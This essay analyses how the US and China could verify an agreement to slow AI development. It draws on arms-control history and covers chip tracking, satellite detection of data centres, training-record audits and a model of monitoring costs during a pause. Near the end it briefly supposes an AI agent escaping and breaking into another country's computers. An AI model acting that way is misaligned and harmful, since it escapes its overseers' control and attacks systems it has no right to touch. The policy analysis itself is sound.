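A government that fears losing control of AI may still break a promise to slow down. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a government that saw a 3% chance of catastrophe would gain 44 by cheating undetected. If its rival discovered the cheating and started racing too, the government would lose 36. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 55%. If the government put the chance of catastrophe at 7%, a 10% chance of discovery would deter it. If it put the chance of catastrophe above 8%, it would not want to cheat even if it expected to go undetected.

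Fear of AI reduces the need for checking but doesn't remove it. Even a frightened government may keep its promise to slow down only if it trusts its rival to do the same, so it needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

### When inspection is itself a danger

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two governments seldom agree to limit weapons when both would save money by doing so. Part of the answer is that each fears the other will cheat. A state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors would also learn things that help their own government win a war.

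In one model of arms control, one state may arm and another watches it. The watching state must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter it. But it must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Suppose inspectors need access to 40 of a country's 100 military sites to deter cheating, and access to more than 60 would show an enemy how to defeat that country. Access to any number from 40 to 60 would then work. If access to 30 sites already revealed too much, no agreement with inspectors would be possible.

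A state can sometimes check that a rival is keeping its promise without sending inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could also make bombers, and only inspectors could tell which it was making. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

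A government that refuses inspections isn't necessarily hiding a violation. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, so Iraq had another reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but after the 2003 invasion investigators found that Iraq had none. China might likewise turn American inspectors away from a data centre for reasons other than hiding a training run.

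Coe and Vaynman attribute domestic opposition to arms control mainly to this problem, which is probably too simple. Reagan, for example, refused to trade away his missile defense program for reasons that had little to do with inspections.

### Where AI falls

A large data centre is too big to hide easily, but an outside observer can't tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. In a July paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that nobody can count and cap AI like a class of weapons because it is a general-purpose technology. That is a fair objection to counting models but a weaker one to counting chips, which are physical objects.

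Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites, which usually hold fewer military secrets, and private companies own most AI data centres. But a data centre may contain a model worth billions of dollars, which an inspector might be able to copy. A list of data centres would also help a government planning to sabotage them.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987, which NATO obtained by deploying missiles and offering to remove them, shows how negotiators can reduce this danger. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

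From 1986 the Americans reduced their demands to continuous access to only one Soviet missile factory. They designed a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Magna, Utah.

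Moscow could still have hidden some violations, as Coe and Vaynman point out, but both governments judged the risk acceptable. An AI agreement could follow the sensor's principle by using checks that establish one fact and reveal nothing else. Watching the gate would be less useful for AI than for missiles, which have to leave a factory by road or rail, because a model can leave a data centre through a cable.

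### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development and production of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union later signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

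Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still making biological weapons. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991. The belief may have been partly an excuse. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, so it did not start because of doubts about Nixon's promise to give up these weapons. But Washington may have encouraged those doubts. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

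One-sided restraint may therefore fail to reassure a rival that cannot check it. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons still made sense, because the United States had little use for them and had nuclear weapons. The United States would give up far more by halting AI work, so it would need China to believe the halt was real. If an American company switched off a data centre, Chinese satellites could see that its cooling towers were cold. That would be more convincing than an announcement, but the company might have moved the work to another site.

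Adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention after it was signed proved difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have done so, saying that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and biological defences.

### Counting chips

Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and track it to a known data centre.

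Counting a country's chips would show how much computing power it had and whether any chips had disappeared, but not how the chips were being used. It would also reveal how short of chips China is, which Beijing has reason to hide while Washington is trying to make the shortage worse.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, calls for tracking smuggled chips separately and using location reports from the chips' own software only as a supplement.

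Home computers are another gap in verification. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concludes that Beijing could not secretly enlist 5 to 10% of the world's computers for a project. A boom in consumer hardware could weaken that argument.

### Power and heat

Chips turn electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

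| Size of site | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 H100s | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is based on a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and spy agencies can probably do better, but none of the owners were trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips if it tried.

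Electricity records might reveal a data centre that satellites had missed, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Foreigners would also need the local utility's help to see the records. A government could avoid the grid altogether by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, which is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

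Heat and power reveal almost nothing about a model, so this method is fairly safe for the observed country, although it does show an attacker where to aim. Whether it detects enough depends on what the agreement bans. The proposed treaty would allow at most 10²⁴ operations for training one model. A site with 10,000 H100s would perform that many in about three days if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which the same site would take nearly eight years to reach. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ban on giant training runs, but enforcing a strict limit would require finding much smaller sites.

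Verification also gets harder every year. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site small enough to escape notice could do about ten times as much computing on the same power after five years.

### Records of training runs

Checkers would need records to learn what known chips are doing. A laboratory could declare each large training run and store its code, data and snapshots of the model at different stages. Checkers would rerun a few short stretches to see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. They would then use power meters, or devices that read the traffic between chips, to compare the computing power used for all the declared work with what the data centre could have supplied. A large gap would suggest a secret training run.

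Checking a laboratory's training records by rerunning part of the training could catch it if it trained an oversized model in a known data centre. The check would miss a run at a hidden site, or a better training method that achieved more within the permitted limit. A skilled cheat might also forge records that passed the partial rerun. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that states will probably be able to evade such technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

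Records would also expose the most, because they contain everything a rival needs to copy the model. Baker and colleagues suggest checking them on small groups of computers that both governments have physically secured. Such a system could report only whether the laboratory passed, much as the INF sensor did. Both governments would have to trust the equipment, and Beijing might suspect that American chips contained a back door, as Pakistani officials suspected American warhead locks did.

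### Inspectors and insiders

According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. They could also confirm that chips were switched off. A complete halt would therefore be easier to check than a slowdown in which the same chips kept serving customers, but companies would lose far more money from a halt and resist it harder. Inspectors would miss sites they did not know about, and they might learn about security measures and military customers at the sites they visited.

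People working on a secret project can reveal it wherever it is. This matters most for limits on research, because *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that research needs relatively few chips and is harder to detect than a data centre. The paper recommends interviews with staff, which the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows, and secure channels for whistleblowers.

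If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the figure falls to 18%. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed thousands of people and avoided a major defection for about fifteen years, which suggests that loyalty and fear can keep each person's chance of reporting very low. American companies leak more than Chinese ones, so whistleblowers would probably reveal more to Beijing than to Washington. An informant may also hand over secrets unrelated to the violation.

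Several weak methods together can still deter cheating. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one of them would is 66%, more than the 55% in the example above. But the methods may not be independent, because one well-hidden site might defeat all three.

### How computing growth shortens the time to respond

Discovering a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is about how that time changes during a pause. In its scenario, two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes capability work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. That is twice its original lag, because the follower makes 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader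 and has less to learn as it gets closer.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The longer the follower waits before cheating, the more chips it has and the less time it needs to catch up once it starts. The leader must then look harder to detect the cheating in time.

With the values Gan chose, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring.

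| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research, and checking that it does, extends the limit to 25.5 months because cooperation is then worth more. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

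More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then begin at the original cost. A bargain that gave China more chips in return for a pause could therefore make the pause harder to enforce.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan invented the national values and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. It also treats being overtaken as a serious loss, even though the leader in the example would restart after 36 months and still finish first. The only downside of monitoring it includes is the resources that monitoring uses. Adding the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe would probably make the dates earlier.

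Gan also assumes that the leader restarts once it finds cheating. In an August paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since Washington publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it but did not withdraw until 2019.

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than its dates. If computing power grows during a pause, the time to respond shrinks, even though neither country's AI has visibly improved. Negotiators could prevent this by freezing the number of chips as well as training runs. New data centres large enough to matter are visible from space, so this would be one of the easier limits to check. The AI Futures Project's own plan, which has the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, would probably need a limit like this to last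 that long.

### Acting early or waiting for stronger evidence

Stronger evidence of danger would make both governments more willing to pause, but it could also weaken enforcement. In one version of Gan's example, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader is so frightened that it would stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. The follower therefore has no reason to fear being caught until safety research makes the leader's threat to restart believable, which takes 6.1 months. The agreement is worth its cost only until month 10.4. When a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days at the original cost.

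Gan's model measures time from the start of the pause, so it gives no reason to pause as early as possible. The better reasons not to wait concern chips. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to find. Meanwhile, better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI model.

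The two governments could prepare to check a pause long before either was frightened enough to accept one. They could register new chips, practise inspections at one data centre in each country and test a shared system for checking records. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Beijing would find registration hard to accept while Washington was using chip controls against it, so practice inspections may be the better place to start.

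Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union began cooperating fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that an AI disaster might also lead to cooperation. If the tools for verifying an agreement were not ready by then, the two presidents would have to rely on inspectors and informants, or sign a treaty with no formal verification system, like the Biological Weapons Convention.

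### Promises that need little checking

How much checking a promise needs depends on what a government could gain by breaking it.

| Promise | What cheating would gain | How the other side could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Report dangerous incidents | Less embarrassment | The victim may notice the break-in |
| Keep people in charge of nuclear launches | Very little | It probably could not |
| Publish alignment research | A small technical lead | Mostly through leaks |
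| Build no more large data centres | More computing power later | Satellite images |
| Stop the largest training runs | Possibly a decisive lead | Several methods together, some of them untested |

The nuclear promise is almost impossible to verify, since neither government would let the other examine its command systems. Both may still keep it, because neither is known to want to break it. One country's notice that an AI agent has escaped is easier to check if the agent has broken into the other country's computers. The planned channel for reporting incidents can still be useful if some incidents go unreported.

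The Center for American Progress proposes that both governments promise to publish their latest research on alignment and control. Neither could be sure that the other had published everything, but the think tank considers some of this research worth publishing even if China publishes nothing.

A promise to stop the largest training runs is much more tempting to break, and the evidence of a violation would be inside buildings that both governments want to keep private. Even if an agreement provides for good inspections, a government can later stop them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how, in February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of New START, then the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Satellites could still count missile silos. If China expelled inspectors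 from its data centres, Washington could tell from satellites that the buildings were running, but not whether they were training a new model.
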